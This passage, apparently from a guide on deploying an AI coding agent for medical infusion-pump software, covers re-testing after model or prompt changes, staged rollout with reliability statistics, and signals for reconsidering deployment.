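The result applies to one model, with its instructions and tools, doing one kind of work. Changing any of these can change how many defects the agent introduces or which ones the checks miss.

| What has changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model, including an update under the same name | Stored tasks, then a trial of reviewers with the new model's defects |
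| The prompt or standing instructions | Stored tasks |
| The agent's tools, such as access to the test suite | Stored tasks, plus the yield of any check that the agent can now run itself |
| The domain or integrity level | The full comparison, with engineers who do that work |
| The reviewers, or the amount of code each one reads | The trial of reviewers |

Stored tasks are necessary because models change faster than a company can collect data. At 500 changes a month, a test that needs 14,300 changes from the agent would take more than two years, and the model would probably be obsolete by the end. The manufacturer can keep a few hundred finished tasks whose defects it knows well, and have both the old and the new version of the agent do them. Because both versions do the same tasks, differences in difficulty between tasks don't distort the comparison, so smaller trials are informative. The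 tasks must stay private, since a model that has seen the solutions will do better on them than on new work.

The manufacturer should compare each new version with the original human baseline, not just with the previous version. If each update is allowed to be half a percentage point worse than the last, four updates could raise the rate from 2.34% to 4.34% without any of them failing. The manufacturer therefore needs to keep its old human-written code and records, especially if its engineers now use AI for most of their work.

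### Releasing in stages

Even after the agent's program has passed the acceptance test and met the standards' requirements, the manufacturer should release it gradually. It can begin by running the new program beside the old one on recorded inputs, without connecting the new program to a motor. Engineers then examine every case in which the two programs' outputs differ, though this won't reveal mistakes that both programs make.

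Next, the manufacturer might put the program into 200 pumps at a few hospitals. If each pump runs for 12 hours a day over 90 days, that is 216,000 hours. If no dangerous failure occurs in that time, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the rate of dangerous failures is below 1 in 72,000 hours. This is far from proof of safety, but the trial would reveal a program much worse than expected while only 200 pumps were using it.

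A 1993 calculation by Littlewood and Strigini can guide how quickly to expand. If all we know about a program is that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failure is *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*). That probability is 50% if the next stage has the same number of pump-hours, and 9% if it has ten times as many. The manufacturer knows more than this, so its real chances are better, but going from 200 pumps straight to the whole fleet would still be a large step. Hospitals should also keep some pumps on the old program, in case a shared error stops all the new ones at once.

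### Signals that should reopen the decision

A dangerous failure, or a near miss that a nurse caught in time, is the clearest reason to stop the release and reconsider the decision to deploy. The manufacturer should also reconsider if users and later tests find more defects than it predicted. Once they have found more than 80 defects in a program that was estimated to have 80, the estimate is wrong and so is any worst-case limit based on it. The manufacturer needn't wait that long, because if they have found 60 after six months and the reports aren't slowing down, the estimate is probably too low.

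The rate of follow-up fixes can give an earlier warning. At a rate of 2.34%, 400 merged changes in a month should lead to about 9 fixes. Chance alone would produce 18 or more in fewer than one month in a hundred, so a month with that many deserves an investigation.

Ten failure reports from 200 pumps are much more worrying than ten from 20,000, so each pump should record its operating hours and software version.

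The manufacturer should also monitor its own checks. If reviewers begin to find fewer of the defects it plants, or read much faster than before, more of the agent's defects will reach hospitals even if the agent hasn't changed.

The manufacturer should also reconsider the decision to deploy when hospitals change how they use the pump. Littlewood and Strigini warn that we can't yet use a program's reliability in one setting to predict its reliability in another. The pump's code worked with 50 ml syringes but failed when the company reused it for one-litre bags. Before hospitals start using a new drug, a larger bag or a longer infusion, the manufacturer has to test the program with those settings, however many hours it has already run without a failure.
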